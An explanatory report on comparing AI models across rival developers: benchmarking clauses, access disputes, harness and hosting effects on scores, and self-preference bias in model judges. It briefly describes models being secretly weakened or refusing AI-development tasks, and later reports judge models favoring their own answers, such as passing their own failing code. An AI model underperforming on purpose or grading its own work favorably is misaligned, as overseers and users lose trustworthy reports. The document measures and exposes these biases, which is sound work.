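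Visible safeguards also affect scores. Suppose Fable 5 can solve 70% of the tasks on some test and Opus 4.8 can solve 60%, and a safeguard flags a fifth of the tasks regardless of difficulty. With the safeguard off, Fable 5 scores 70%. If Opus 4.8 takes over the flagged tasks, the score is 68% (0.8 × 70 + 0.2 × 60). If the API refuses them and the evaluator counts refusals as failures, the score is 56%. An evaluator could report any of these as Fable 5's score. Readers can tell which score they are seeing only if the evaluator reports the number of flagged requests and how it scored them.

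Hidden weakening is harder to detect. One method is to write each task in two versions that need the same mathematics and programming, one about training a language model and the other about, say, weather forecasting. If the model does much worse on the language-model version, and other models do not, hidden weakening is a likely cause.

### What the contracts allow

Anthropic's commercial terms forbid customers to use Claude "to build a competing product or service, including to train competing AI models", unless Anthropic approves. ConductAtlas, which tracks companies' terms, reproduces the clause, and Anthropic's terms for schools use the same wording. Customers also may not reverse engineer the service. The business agreement OpenAI used in mid-2025 similarly bans using its models' output "to develop artificial intelligence models that compete" with its products, with some exceptions.

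Neither ban mentions testing. A university that runs Claude on a benchmark isn't building a competing product, but a rival developer is, and its test results will influence that product. If OpenAI learns from a test that Claude is better at repairing old code, it will presumably try to make GPT better at that too. The same test can therefore be both a legitimate comparison and a step in product development, and the contract leaves unclear whether the bans cover it.

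Some software companies go further and forbid customers to publish test results. Programmers call this a DeWitt clause, after David DeWitt, a database researcher at the University of Wisconsin. In 1983 DeWitt and two colleagues published speed tests of several database systems, and Oracle's did badly. Oracle then barred its customers from publishing benchmarks without permission, and other database companies did the same. A vendor with such a clause can permit flattering results and block the rest, so readers may see a biased selection even if every published test is accurate.

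Amazon's cloud business, AWS, takes almost the opposite approach. Its service terms of May 11, 2026 allow customers to benchmark its services on two conditions. Customers must disclose "all information necessary to replicate" the test, both to AWS and in anything they publish. They must also let AWS test their own products and publish the results, even if those products' terms forbid it. A post on Hacklines suggests that Amazon could use this to respond to competitors that have DeWitt clauses. It compares the effect to copyleft software licences, which require anyone who distributes a modified version to offer it on the same terms.

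Amazon sells its Nova models through AWS, so the clause matters for AI comparisons. If OpenAI benchmarked Nova there, it would lose the right to object when Amazon published benchmarks of GPT. OpenAI could still refuse to sell Amazon access, because the clause covers only testing and publication.

The duty to disclose helps readers but creates a problem for evaluators with private tests. Nobody can replicate a test without the questions, so on a literal reading the evaluator must give them to Amazon, which trains its own models, even if the evaluator publishes nothing. AWS promises not to use customers' content to compete with them. That would help if benchmark questions count as customers' content, but an evaluator with a valuable private test should get written confirmation that they do before running it.

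AWS is much stricter about services it has not fully released. It owns the observations customers make while testing a preview, and customers may use them only for internal evaluation. Even the existence of a preview can be confidential. Evaluators therefore usually need a rival's permission to include its unreleased model in a comparison. Some developers also want a say in what outside evaluators publish.

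### Three disputes over access

In June 2025, Anthropic withdrew nearly all of the capacity for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 3.7 Sonnet that it had provided to Windsurf, a code editor, with less than a week's notice, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts Claude access for Windsurf after OpenAI's $3B takeover news* (2025). Bloomberg had reported a few days earlier that OpenAI planned to buy Windsurf for $3 billion. Windsurf replied that it had always been willing to pay for the capacity, and that Anthropic's conduct would harm others in the industry. Its users could still use Claude in the editor by paying Anthropic directly through their own API accounts.

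Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, confirmed that Windsurf lost its supply of Claude mainly because of OpenAI's reported purchase of the company, saying it would be "odd for us to be selling Claude to OpenAI". He also cited a shortage of computing power. But van Klinken (2025) pointed out in *Windsurf, acquired by OpenAI, gets the cold shoulder from Anthropic* that nobody had confirmed the purchase. The deal later fell through.

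News broke on August 1 that Anthropic had revoked OpenAI's access to the Claude API. Anthropic said that OpenAI's technical staff had been using Claude Code, its coding tool, ahead of GPT-5, and called this "a direct violation of our terms of service". OpenAI replied that testing other companies' systems to measure progress and improve safety was standard in the industry. The Decoder's *Anthropic blocks OpenAI from accessing Claude models over alleged contract breach* cites a WIRED report that OpenAI had connected Claude to its internal tools and systems and systematically compared it with OpenAI's own models on coding, creative writing and the handling of requests involving self-harm, defamation and child sexual abuse material.

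Both companies may have been describing the same work accurately, since OpenAI was comparing models while preparing a competing product. Anthropic said it would still give OpenAI access for benchmarking and safety evaluations. This exception was sensible, but it left Anthropic to decide which of its rival's tests qualified.

OpenAI, the supplier in the dispute over Cursor, gave notice on August 28, 2026, and proposed November 12 as the last day of supply. Its contract allowed it to cancel for a limited time after Cursor changed owners, and OpenAI said it was giving the longest notice the contract provided for. Besides Musk's admission about xAI, it complained that Twitter had broken a contract with OpenAI after Musk bought Twitter. It also said it would not supply future models to Cursor in the meantime. IDC, a market research firm, reported that Musk "couldn't care less".

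OpenAI let the November deadline pass without cutting Cursor off, and the two sides announced their new agreement on December 2. Constantin reports that the agreement includes stronger protections on the use of OpenAI's models and their outputs, and that OpenAI credited technical progress by both companies' teams. The protections presumably address OpenAI's distrust of SpaceX, but outsiders can't judge how well without seeing the terms.

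The dispute may explain why CursorBench 4.0 listed no GPT-6 models in early November, though Cursor might have had another reason. Anthropic ranked first on that list, but the only OpenAI models it was compared with were older ones.

Anthropic kept supplying Cursor after the purchase, although SpaceX's Grok competes with Claude. IDC's *OpenAI's Cursor Withdrawal Heats Up the Battle for Agentic Coding* (2026) contrasts this with Anthropic's treatment of Windsurf and suggests that Anthropic values the computing power it gets from SpaceX. If that is right, an evaluator's access to a rival's models can depend on what else the two companies trade.

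### Are the restrictions justified?

Developers have good reason to worry about copying. A company can train its own model on a better model's answers, a method known as distillation, to gain some of that model's ability without seeing its weights or training data. Musk's testimony shows that this happens between large American developers. IDC points out that an editor like Cursor produces many useful answers, from bug fixes to code reviews, though nobody had accused Cursor of misusing them.

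A developer can't assume that a test is harmless just because it produces far fewer answers than a popular product does, since there may still be enough to train on. In the experiment by Bansal and Maini, two copies of a model developed noticeably different styles after each was trained on 10,000 answers from a different model. MMLU alone has about 14,000 test questions. A multiple-choice letter teaches a model very little, but a full record of how a rival's model repaired a program could teach it a lot.

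A contract can allow testing but forbid training on the test answers. It can also require the evaluator to keep the answers away from its training staff and delete them after a fixed time. These terms wouldn't stop a company that intended to cheat, but neither would a ban on testing. Anthropic's system card for Fable 5, quoted in Willison's *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (2026), refers to "the actors most willing to violate these terms". Such companies can buy access under another name and keep quiet. An evaluator that wants to publish its results can't hide its testing, because publication would reveal the breach, so a ban mostly stops the comparisons that readers would get to see.

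The security argument depends on the level of access. A model with its filters off may give real help to a hacker, and stolen weights can't be recalled, so a developer is right to be careful about whom it trusts with either. The argument is much weaker for the ordinary API, which the developer already sells to the public. Developers can reasonably withhold reasoning traces to protect trade secrets, since a rival could use them to train its own model to solve problems the same way. But without the traces, an evaluator can't check whether the model reached a right answer by a shortcut that would fail elsewhere.

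The developers have a good case for limiting what rivals do with a model's answers, but a poor one for stopping rivals from testing it at all. Refusing to supply a competitor's product also differs from refusing to be tested. Cursor needed enough capacity to serve all its customers, while a benchmark may need only a few thousand requests. Anthropic recognized the difference in 2025 when it offered OpenAI continued access for evaluations. OpenAI made no such offer in its notice to SpaceX a year later.

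### What to ask about a published comparison

**Which version of each model did the evaluator test?** The evaluator should give the exact version and the test date, because developers sometimes update a model without changing its name. It should also say whether its own model was already available to customers. A company that tests its next model against a rival's current one may get an accurate result, but the rival may have a new model out by the time customers can buy the company's.

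**Did the evaluator have the same access to both models?** An evaluator with more access to its own model can test that model again through the public API, as an ordinary customer would. The difference between the two scores shows how much the extra access raised the score. If the model scores 74% with full access and 70% through the API, a three-point lead over a rival tested only through the API means little, and 70% is the fairer figure to compare.

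Readers should know the terms under which the evaluator tested the rival's model, including whether the rival approved the test, saw the results first or could block publication. They should also know if the evaluator left out a model because the terms forbade testing it or publishing the result. For such a model, a blank entry marked "no permission" in the results table is much more informative than a missing row.

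**Could the rival withdraw access?** If so, the evaluator had a reason to avoid offending it and may be unable to repeat the test later. Cursor was in this position in autumn 2026 and could have said so next to its scores for OpenAI's models. Grok Build now carries the GPT-6 family, so if the next CursorBench list omits those models, a lack of access would no longer explain why.

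## Checking how and where the rival's model was run

An evaluator with access to a rival's model still has to decide which harness to use, how much reasoning time to allow, when to stop the model and whose servers to run it on. Each of these choices can change a score by more than the lead a company advertises.

### Grok 4.5's two scores on DeepSWE

DeepSWE is a programming test from the data company Datacurve. Its 113 tasks are new work on 91 open-source code repositories, according to Epoch AI. The *Grok 4.5 Model Card* (2026) from SpaceXAI, formerly xAI, lists scores for Grok 4.5 of 62.0% on version 1.0 of the test and 53% on version 1.1. Grok leads Anthropic's Opus 4.8 by about 6 points on version 1.0 but trails it by 6 on version 1.1.

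SpaceX ran neither test, although Handy AI called the first result "provider-run". Artificial Analysis, a testing company that develops no models, ran version 1.0 with each model in its developer's harness: Grok in Grok Build (then the name of SpaceX's command-line coding tool), Claude in Claude Code and GPT in Codex. Datacurve ran version 1.1 with every model in mini-swe-agent, which gives a model little more than a command line. Both the harness and the version therefore changed between the two results.

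Datacurve's *DeepSWE v1.1* (2026) helps separate the two. It kept the tasks but dropped some unreliable tests and graded, in a clean environment, only the code a model had formally submitted. Datacurve ran ten combinations of model and effort level on both versions, apparently in mini-swe-agent each time. Scores changed by −3.8 to +9.1 points, averaging +0.9.

Grok wasn't among the ten. If its score had changed by the average amount, the new version would have raised it by about 1 point and the change of harness would have lowered it by about 10. Even if the new version had lowered Grok's score by 3.8 points, the worst result in the group, about 5 points of the gap would remain. Most of the gap therefore probably comes from the harness, although that remainder also includes any other differences between the two evaluators' methods and chance, since nine points is only about ten tasks. By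 August, Artificial Analysis listed Grok 4.5 at 60% in Grok Build, which would reduce the estimated harness effect to about 8 points.

| Model | Version 1.0, developer's own harness | Version 1.0, mini-swe-agent | Version 1.1, mini-swe-agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 66.1% | – | 70% |
| GPT-5.5 | 64.3% | 70% | 67% |
| Grok 4.5 | 62.0% | – | 53% |
| Opus 4.8 | 55.8% | 58% | 59% |

GPT-5.5 scored about 6 points higher on version 1.0 outside OpenAI's harness, and Opus 4.8 scored about 2 points higher outside Anthropic's. Grok is the only model in the table that scored lower in mini-swe-agent. SpaceX may have trained it to rely on tools that mini-swe-agent lacks, or Grok Build may be a very good harness.

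The choice of score also affects the home advantage that Grok 4.5 seemed to have on CursorBench. The estimate of 13.2 points came from version 1.1 of DeepSWE. With version 1.0, where Grok trails Fable 5 by only 4.1 points, the estimate is 0.3 points. The comparison with Terminal-Bench still suggests an advantage, but half of the evidence for it depends on the harness.

SpaceX published both scores and stated who had run each, so readers can choose the one that fits their needs. The 62.0% is the relevant score for customers who will use Grok in SpaceX's own tool, while a company that plans to put Grok behind its own simple tools can expect something closer to 53%.

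No model developer owns mini-swe-agent, but it may still suit some models better than others. Datacurve compared it with three developers' own harnesses and concluded that it matched or beat all of them. *Auditing DeepSWE* objects that the comparison used only ten tasks, run once each, with no estimate of error. Each task accounted for 10 percentage points of the score, so the comparison could easily have missed an effect as large as Grok's.

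### Why evaluators run their own models best

The clearest way to measure a harness's effect on scores is to run the same models in two harnesses. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Code vs. Grok Build* does this with two models that neither harness's owner made. GLM-5.3-Flash, from the Chinese developer Z.ai, scored 39 in Claude Code and 35 in Grok Build on an index of three coding tests. OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna scored 22 and 25. With the same tasks and grading, GLM's lead was therefore 17 points in Anthropic's Claude Code and 10 in SpaceX's Grok Build.

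A developer's own harness doesn't always get the best results from its model. Artificial Analysis' *Claude CodeとGrok Build* reports that Opus 4.7 at medium effort scored 27% on DeepSWE in Claude Code, while its *Cursor CLI vs. Grok Build* reports a score of 32% in Cursor's harness. Cursor had many customers who used Claude, so it had good reason to make Claude work well. But the Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* found that GPT models did better in OpenAI's own harness, Codex, than in a plain command-line harness, by 4% for GPT-5.4 and 25% for GPT-5.

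Still, a developer usually knows things about its model that a rival doesn't. OpenAI published scores for gpt-oss-20b, a model whose weights anyone can download, without disclosing the tools used in the tests. Mavrin (2026), in *In harmony with gpt-oss*, identified the tools by prompting the model without describing any, since it still called the ones from its training. Mavrin then built a harness with those tools and the model's native message format, and the model scored 60.4% on SWE-bench Verified, against OpenAI's published 60.7%. According to Mavrin, nobody had independently reproduced the published scores before. A competitor using an ordinary harness could have reported a much lower score in good faith.

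Debugging adds to the problem. If a company's engineers expect their own model to score 60% on a test and it scores 40%, they look for a fault in the set-up. They may have no strong expectation for a rival's model, and a score of 40% suits the company, so they will fix more of the faults that hurt their own model, even if nobody intends to treat the rival unfairly.

An evaluator can guard against this by first reproducing a score that the rival has published. The Center for AI Safety compared its results for two Claude models with Anthropic's own. It measured 51.4% for Opus 4.5, where Anthropic had reported 51.6%, and 56.7% for Opus 4.6, where Anthropic had reported 53.4%. A score that is this close to the rival's own, or higher, makes it unlikely that the evaluator handicapped the model. The evaluator can also ask the rival which settings it recommends, then publish the results with and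 without them.

A company that copies a rival's published score avoids the risk of running the rival's model badly, but it then compares results from different evaluators. For Terminal-Bench 2.1, SpaceXAI ran Grok 4.5 in Grok Build and took its competitors' scores from their own reports or from leaderboards. It reported 83.3% for Grok and 78.9% for Opus 4.8. When Artificial Analysis ran both models, each in its developer's harness, both scored 84%. SpaceXAI's figure for Grok was about right, but Grok's 4.4-point lead disappeared when the same evaluator tested both models.

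### Effort, time limits and failed runs

Most leading models now have a setting for how much they reason before answering. On DeepSWE, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna scored 6% with no reasoning, 37% at medium effort and 57% at "xhigh", according to Artificial Analysis' *Claude Code vs. Codex*. An evaluator could therefore rank its own model above a better rival by turning up its own model's reasoning and leaving the rival's at the default setting.

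Running every model at maximum effort doesn't fully solve this. On the November coding index, Anthropic's Fable 5.2 scored 58 at both "high" effort ($7.51 per task) and "xhigh" ($15.47), but 56 at "max" ($44.22). It is better to report scores and costs at several effort levels, so that buyers can compare models at the price they are willing to pay.

Some developers try more than one harness and report the best result. According to LLM Reference's *DeepSWE 1.1*, a page that collects scores, Alibaba's Qwen team ran its model in both Claude Code and mini-swe-agent and reported the higher score. Moonshot used Claude Code for its Kimi model, while Google used mini-swe-agent for Gemini. Picking the better of two runs raises a score even if the harnesses are equally good. If each run has an independent random error with a standard deviation of σ, the better score is too high by σ/√π on average,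 or 1.7 points when σ is 3 points. Reporting the best run is fair only if every model gets the same number of attempts.

Time and token limits can also favor one side. A limit that a company set while testing its own fast model may cut off a slower rival just before it finishes. On the DeepSWE leaderboard, a model fails a task if it runs out of time or fills its context window (the amount of text it can handle at once), but errors on the provider's side don't count as failures. A US government directive suspended access to Fable 5 partway through Datacurve's tests, and 73 of the model's 2,260 runs did not finish, so Datacurve left them out. If it had counted them as failures, and they had been spread evenly, Fable 5's score would have dropped from 70% to about 68%.

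An evaluator can also leave out refusals instead of counting them as failures. SpaceX ran every model in Grok Build on its in-house test of 29 AI development tasks. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol refused two of the tasks, and SpaceX excluded those from the scores. Artificial Analysis' *Coding Agent Index Methodology* scores a refused task as zero. A model that refused two tasks and solved 15 of the other 27 would get 56% under SpaceX's rule and 52% under Artificial Analysis' rule. SpaceX chose the rule that gave its rival a higher score, although running the rival's model in Grok Build may have lowered it.

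A careless set-up can also let models cheat. The Center for AI Safety warns that a model with an unrestricted command line can search a project's history, or the internet, for the original fix. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* describes blocking the network and deleting all history after the date of each problem. If an evaluator closes these routes in one model's harness but not in another's, part of the difference in their scores will come from one model having more opportunity to cheat.

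### When another company hosts the model

A customer who uses a model through a cloud also depends on the host's decisions. The host may compress the weights, storing each number with fewer bits, to save memory and money. It may allow a shorter context than the developer does. It chooses a template, which turns a conversation into the exact text the model receives, and it sets the defaults for reasoning effort and randomness. Any of these choices can make the model perform worse, even though its name stays the same.

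This is easiest to see with open-weight models, because many companies can host the same one. In August 2025, Artificial Analysis tested OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b on the AIME 2025 mathematics exam through a range of hosts. The model scored 93.3% on several hosts, 83.3% on Amazon, 80.0% on Microsoft and 36.7% on CompactifAI, which specializes in compressed models. The exam has 30 problems, so Microsoft's version got about four fewer right than the best versions.

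A Microsoft engineer explained that the company had been using old serving software that ignored the effort setting, so every request ran at medium effort. Microsoft fixed it within days. High effort nearly doubled the share of tasks the model solved on SWE-rebench, a coding leaderboard. Microsoft had a large stake in OpenAI and no obvious reason to make an OpenAI model look bad. The mistake shows that a host can easily weaken a model by accident, and it would be hard to tell such an accident from a deliberate choice.

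A developer's own service isn't always the best place to test its model. Anthropic reported in September 2025 that a routing fault had sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to the wrong kind of server. In the worst hour, the fault affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests on Anthropic's service, while the peak on Amazon Bedrock was 0.18%. A competitor that tested Sonnet 4 during that hour would have got a fairer result through Amazon.

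An evaluator can download an open model and run the original weights itself, as Artificial Analysis did with GLM-5.3-Flash. If a host's version scores clearly lower at the same settings, the host is the likely cause. With a closed model, the evaluator can send the same tasks to both the developer's service and the host's, preferably on several days. A host that publishes a comparison of its own model with one it resells should do this routinely, because it controls the quality of both.

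### What the clouds rank and what they can see

The large clouds also help their customers choose between models. By 2025, Microsoft's Foundry catalog had leaderboards that ranked models by quality, safety, cost and speed, including Microsoft's own and those of competitors. All three clouds also offered tools with which customers could run their own comparisons, often with a model judge:

- Microsoft asked the customer to supply the judge, and its instructions recommended OpenAI's GPT models.
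- Amazon had the customer pick a judge from a list that included its own Nova models as well as Claude, Llama and Mistral models.
- Google used one of its own Gemini models unless the customer chose otherwise.

Amazon's approach is the best of these because it makes the customer think about the choice. Many people never change a default, so with Google's default, a Gemini model judges many comparisons that include Gemini. Customers can at least repeat a test with another judge.

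Readers can't check how a rival's model was run when a host reports only a conclusion. Microsoft's coding service GitHub (2026) told customers in July that Grok 4.5 "showed strong results" in GitHub's internal testing, but gave no scores, settings or names of competing models. The statement favors a rival's product, which GitHub had just begun to offer. It may well be accurate, but it is closer to a seller's product description than to an evaluation.

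Hosts can also learn things about a competitor that ordinary evaluators can't. In January 2025, US Federal Trade Commission staff published a report on Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and on Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. They warned that such deals could give the cloud companies sensitive technical and business information unavailable to others. They also raised concerns about access to computing power and the cost to a developer of switching clouds.

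The report was a study and did not accuse any of the companies of breaking the law. That March, Bloomberg reported that the FTC was moving ahead with a separate, broad antitrust investigation of Microsoft, which included its AI business. An agreement in October 2025 extended Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's models and products until 2032.

Such information could bias an evaluation even if the host runs every test correctly. A host that knows when a partner will release its next model can publish its own comparison a week earlier. If it knows which tasks the partner's customers are unhappy with, it can build a test around them. Readers should therefore ask whether the people who designed a host's comparison could see confidential information about the models in it.

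### OpenAI buys a testing tool

Promptfoo is a tool for testing AI applications. Its users write a file that lists prompts, the models to try and the rules for a good answer. The program sends the prompts to each model and scores the replies using fixed rules or a model judge. It can also rerun old tests after an update and attack an application to look for weaknesses, for example by trying to make it leak private data. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to acquire Promptfoo to expand AI application testing capabilities* (2026) reports that the company started in 2024 with an open-source tool, later added a commercial platform and raised $23.6 million from investors.

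Promptfoo had 23 employees. In *Promptfoo is joining OpenAI*, its founders, Webster and D'Angelo, reported that more than 350,000 developers had used the tool, with 130,000 active each month, and that its users included teams at over a quarter of the Fortune 500 companies. Many of these users were presumably comparing OpenAI's models with those of its competitors.

OpenAI (2026) announced on March 9 that it was buying Promptfoo for an undisclosed price. It planned to build Promptfoo's technology into Frontier, its platform for AI agents that do office work, and promised to continue developing the open-source project. Promptfoo's founders also said that the tool would keep supporting "a diverse range of providers and models", but OpenAI's announcement did not include that promise.

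OpenAI could make the tool favor its own models without falsifying any scores. For example, it could support new GPT models on the day of release and Claude models a few weeks later, or choose default settings that suit GPT. It could also reserve the best features for Frontier. If it saw commercial customers' test results, it would learn where its competitors' models fail.

Promptfoo already used an OpenAI model as its usual default judge before the purchase, probably because most of its users had access to one. The open code is also a protection, because anyone can read it, notice a biased default and publish a corrected copy. But somebody would then have to keep that copy working with every new model, which is a lot of work for volunteers.

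Promptfoo has become more important to OpenAI's customers since the purchase. OpenAI (2026) said on June 3 it was winding down Evals, its own testing product, and recommended that users move to Promptfoo. Its guide still describes the tool as open source and lets users choose the provider, so OpenAI appeared to be keeping both promises three months after it announced the purchase. The guide also advises users to recheck any model judge they rebuild, since its scores may not exactly match the old ones.

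Users can test for a later change themselves by saving a set of answers from several models and grading them with both a Promptfoo release from before March 2026 and the current one. If GPT's scores rise and its rivals' don't, something in the grading has changed. Using the same judge in both runs would show whether the cause is a new default judge or something else in the tool.

### Settings a fair comparison must report

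- The harness used for each model, with its version number. SWE-bench warns that even versions 1 and 2 of mini-swe-agent don't give comparable results.
- The version of the test, and whether the evaluator ran every model itself or copied some scores.
- The full prompts and the tools available to each model, including any that the evaluator adapted to one model.
- The reasoning effort, the randomness setting (called temperature) and the cost per task.
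- The limits on time, tokens and context, and how many runs of each model hit them.
- How many times each model attempted each task, and whether the score is an average or the best attempt.
- How the evaluator counted refusals, crashes, service errors and answers from a substitute model.
- Whether the models could use the internet or see later versions of the code.
- The host and the dates of the test and, for open models, how far the host had compressed the weights.
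- A published score that the evaluator reproduced for each rival's model before comparing it with its own, and how close it came.

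## Checking who graded the answers

A developer that uses its own model to grade both its own and its rivals' answers can bias the result even if everyone involved is honest, because it trained the grading model and one of the models being tested toward the same idea of a good answer. If its training rewards short bullet points and a warning at the top, its tested model will tend to write that way and its grading model will tend to give that style higher scores. The grading model may also miss mistakes that it would have made itself.

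Bansal and Maini had only two judges, so they could not separate each judge's bias from the quality of the answers. Separating them requires more judges and the right formula.

### Measuring the same-family lift

*Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) measured same-family lift, the extra support a judge model gives to answers from its own family when answer quality is held fixed. The study used four families of open-weight models: Meta's Llama 3.1, Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, Google's Gemma 2 and 01.AI's Yi 1.5. All four are now old. No model judged its own answers, only those of other models in its family.

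Each of the four families answered the same 194 prompts, which gives six pairs of answers per prompt. A judge from each family compared every pair twice, with the order of the answers swapped the second time, for a total of 194 × 6 × 2 × 4 = 9,312 judgments. A win counted as 1 and a tie as 0.5. If a judge picked different winners in the two orders, the result counted as a tie. The average of these scores is *P*(*j*, *c*), the support that judge *j* gives to candidate *c*.

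The obvious way to look for bias is to compare what a judge gives its own family with what it gives the others:

**naive measure for family *f* = *P*(*f*, *f*) − average of *P*(*f*, *c*) over the other candidates *c***

But this mixes bias with quality. If Qwen writes the best answers, a perfectly fair Qwen judge will still support Qwen the most. In the study, the naive measure followed the candidates' ability almost exactly, with a correlation of 0.95. The solution is to keep the candidate the same and change the judge:

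**same-family lift for family *f* = *P*(*f*, *f*) − average of *P*(*j*, *f*) over the other judges *j***

Every term now refers to the same answers, so their quality cancels out. The Qwen judge gave Qwen 0.620, and the other three judges gave it 0.544 on average, so the lift is 0.076, or 7.6 points. A judge's support for the four candidates always adds up to 2, so the Qwen judge gave the other three an average of 0.460. The naive measure subtracts that average from 0.620 and gives 0.160. Slightly more than half of this apparent bias came from Qwen's answers being better.

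| Family | Support from its own judge | Average support from the other judges | Same-family lift | Naive measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | 54.3% | 45.9% | 8.4 points | 6 points |
| Qwen | 62.0% | 54.4% | 7.6 points | 16 points |
| Yi | 49.7% | 42.1% | 7.6 points | 0 points |
| Llama | 54.2% | 50.9% | 3.4 points | 6 points |

Yi wrote the weakest answers, which hid its judge's bias from the naive measure. Anyone relying on that measure would have rejected the Qwen judge and trusted the Yi judge, although both had the same lift.

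The overall lift was 6.7 percentage points, with a 95% range of 5.3 to 8.4. If neutral judges would split two models 50–50, a judge with that lift would pick the model related to it 56.7% of the time. That equals a lead of about 47 Elo points, well above the leads that developers advertise.

The exact size of the lift is uncertain. Awuni and colleagues analyzed the data in 72 ways and got lifts from 3.9 to 23.1 points. Without the Qwen judge, the lift fell to 3.7. The judges also changed their verdict in 55.4% of cases when the answers changed places, and Gemma's judge did so in 78.8%. Choosing at random would produce only 50%, so the judges were partly choosing by position. Counting these cases as ties removed the effect of position, but it also removed any family bias in those cases.

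The lift is measured against the other judges, who might themselves be wrong. To test this, the researchers had people compare 400 pairs of answers without knowing their source. Two graders agreed on 266 pairs, and accounting for their verdicts did not reduce the family effect. This is reassuring but not conclusive, because the two disagreed on a third of the pairs.

Awuni and colleagues also measured how often the choice of judges changes the winner by comparing a balanced panel of judges from all four families with panels in which one judge shared a family with one of the candidates. The outcome differed in 18.5% of comparisons. Not all of this is favoritism, because any change of judges changes some results. Removing one family from the balanced panel changed between 2.2% and 13.4% of outcomes.

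### When judges give scores

The formula works for votes because every judge has the same amount of support to give. Scores need another step, since some judges are strict with everyone. In *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (2025), a paper on Google's test of that name, GPT-4o gave its own answers 70.7% on one set of questions, while Gemini 1.5 Pro gave them 85.3% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave them 78.5%. The formula gives GPT-4o a lift of −11.2 points, which may reflect harsh grading in general rather than bias against itself.

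The lift a company's judge gives the company's own model is the difference between the judge's score and other judges' scores for that model, minus the same difference for rivals' models. Suppose the judge gives its company's model 80 where other judges give it 78, and gives rivals' models 70 where other judges give them 74. Its scores are 2 points higher for its own company's model and 4 points lower for rivals' models, so the lift is 6 points.

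### Does it help to hide the names?

Awuni and colleagues also measured how predictable each answer was to the judge. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of one). The judges gave the tokens in their own family's answers a typical probability of about 50%, against 25% for other families' answers. After the researchers controlled for this familiarity, the same-family effect shrank by 61%. They don't claim that familiarity causes the bias, and familiar answers may sometimes be better. But if judges favor a familiar style, they will still be biased when the models' names are hidden.

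*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026), a medical study from Stanford, tested this on much newer models. Eight models answered 620 questions from practicing US physicians. Each model then ranked all eight answers, which were shown in random order and without names. The researchers compared the rank each model gave its own answer with the average rank the other seven gave it.

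All eight judges favored their own answers, by 1.22 places on average. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol showed the largest effect, at 2.94 places. It ranked its own answers 1.7 on average, while the other judges ranked them about 4.7. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra came next, at 2.22 places. Ansari and colleagues cite a review that found OpenAI's models are the most common judges in medical AI benchmarks.

Claude Opus 5 ranked its own answers first almost every time. The other judges already put those answers at about second place on average, so it could not have favored itself by much more than one place. Its bias of only 0.97 places therefore doesn't make it a fairer judge than Sol.

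The researchers repeated 200 of the questions with the names showing. The bias was 1.24 places with the names hidden and 1.15 with them visible, so hiding the names did not reduce it. Physicians had not finished reviewing the answers, so it is not yet known whether Sol ranked its own answers too high or the other models ranked them too low.

Chatbots can still favor their own names. In *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models*, Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji (2025) asked three chatbots to attach either their own name or a rival's to each word in lists of good and bad words. On the public websites, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 matched their own names with the good words and the rival's with the bad ones for 87% to 98% of the words. When the researchers ran GPT-4o through the API, the preference disappeared.

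This seems to be because GPT-4o often could not identify itself there. Adding a line saying it was ChatGPT restored the preference, and a line saying it was a rival model made it prefer the rival. The same trick affected more practical judgments, such as rating the safety of a medical chatbot from a short description. When told it was ChatGPT, GPT-4o gave the chatbot 4.77 if the description said it was powered by GPT and 4.61 if it said Gemini. When told it was Gemini, it gave 4.57 for GPT and 5.12 for Gemini.

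The two studies don't necessarily conflict. Lehr and colleagues gave the models little to go on besides a name, while the medical judges had eight full answers to compare. Hiding names is still worthwhile because it takes almost no effort. An evaluator should also remove any mention of the developer from the answers and avoid telling the judge which model it is.

### Can better instructions fix a judge?

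One approach is to replace overall impressions with a list of yes-or-no questions. OpenAI's HealthBench does this with criteria written by people, such as whether an answer tells the patient to seek emergency care. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, found that judges can favor themselves even when the question has a definite answer. They asked twelve models whether pieces of code would pass particular tests, then ran the tests to check. GPT-5 was 20 times as likely to mistakenly pass failing code it had written itself as failing code from an unrelated model. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the ratio was 1.8.

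GPT-5 was right 97% of the time and made few mistakes of any kind, so the figure of 20 is less serious than it sounds. The bias was also much weaker on a test of simple instructions, such as avoiding commas, where it was statistically clear for only two of the twelve judges.

On HealthBench, where the criteria leave more room for opinion, GPT-5 scored its own answers about 4 points higher than a panel of five judges did. A gap that size could change the ranking of closely matched leading models. OpenAI uses a GPT model to grade HealthBench, though that model may not have the same bias. Claude Haiku 4.5 and both Llama judges were less likely to overrate their own answers than other models' answers. Criteria about communication produced more bias than criteria about accuracy, so a benchmark's maintainer can reduce the problem by writing the communication criteria more precisely or giving them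 to human graders.

In *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) measured how much 20 models favored their own answers. They used pairs of answers that two other models, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, had scored as about equal. They counted how often each model chose its own answer in both orders of presentation, and subtracted a baseline, which was how often it chose a given answer when neither was its own. LongCat, from the Chinese company Meituan, chose its own answer 74% of the time against a baseline of 43%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose its own only 19% of the time against a baseline of 42%.

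For four models with a large bias in their own favor, the researchers then changed the instructions. The judge compared two answers on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity instead of scoring each answer separately, and the answer that won at least three of the five won overall. This reduced the bias by 31.5% on average, so most of it remained. Most of the reduction came from LongCat, whose bias fell by 70%, while the other three improved by less than 20% on average. Asking the judge to explain its reasoning first did not reliably help and sometimes made the bias slightly worse.

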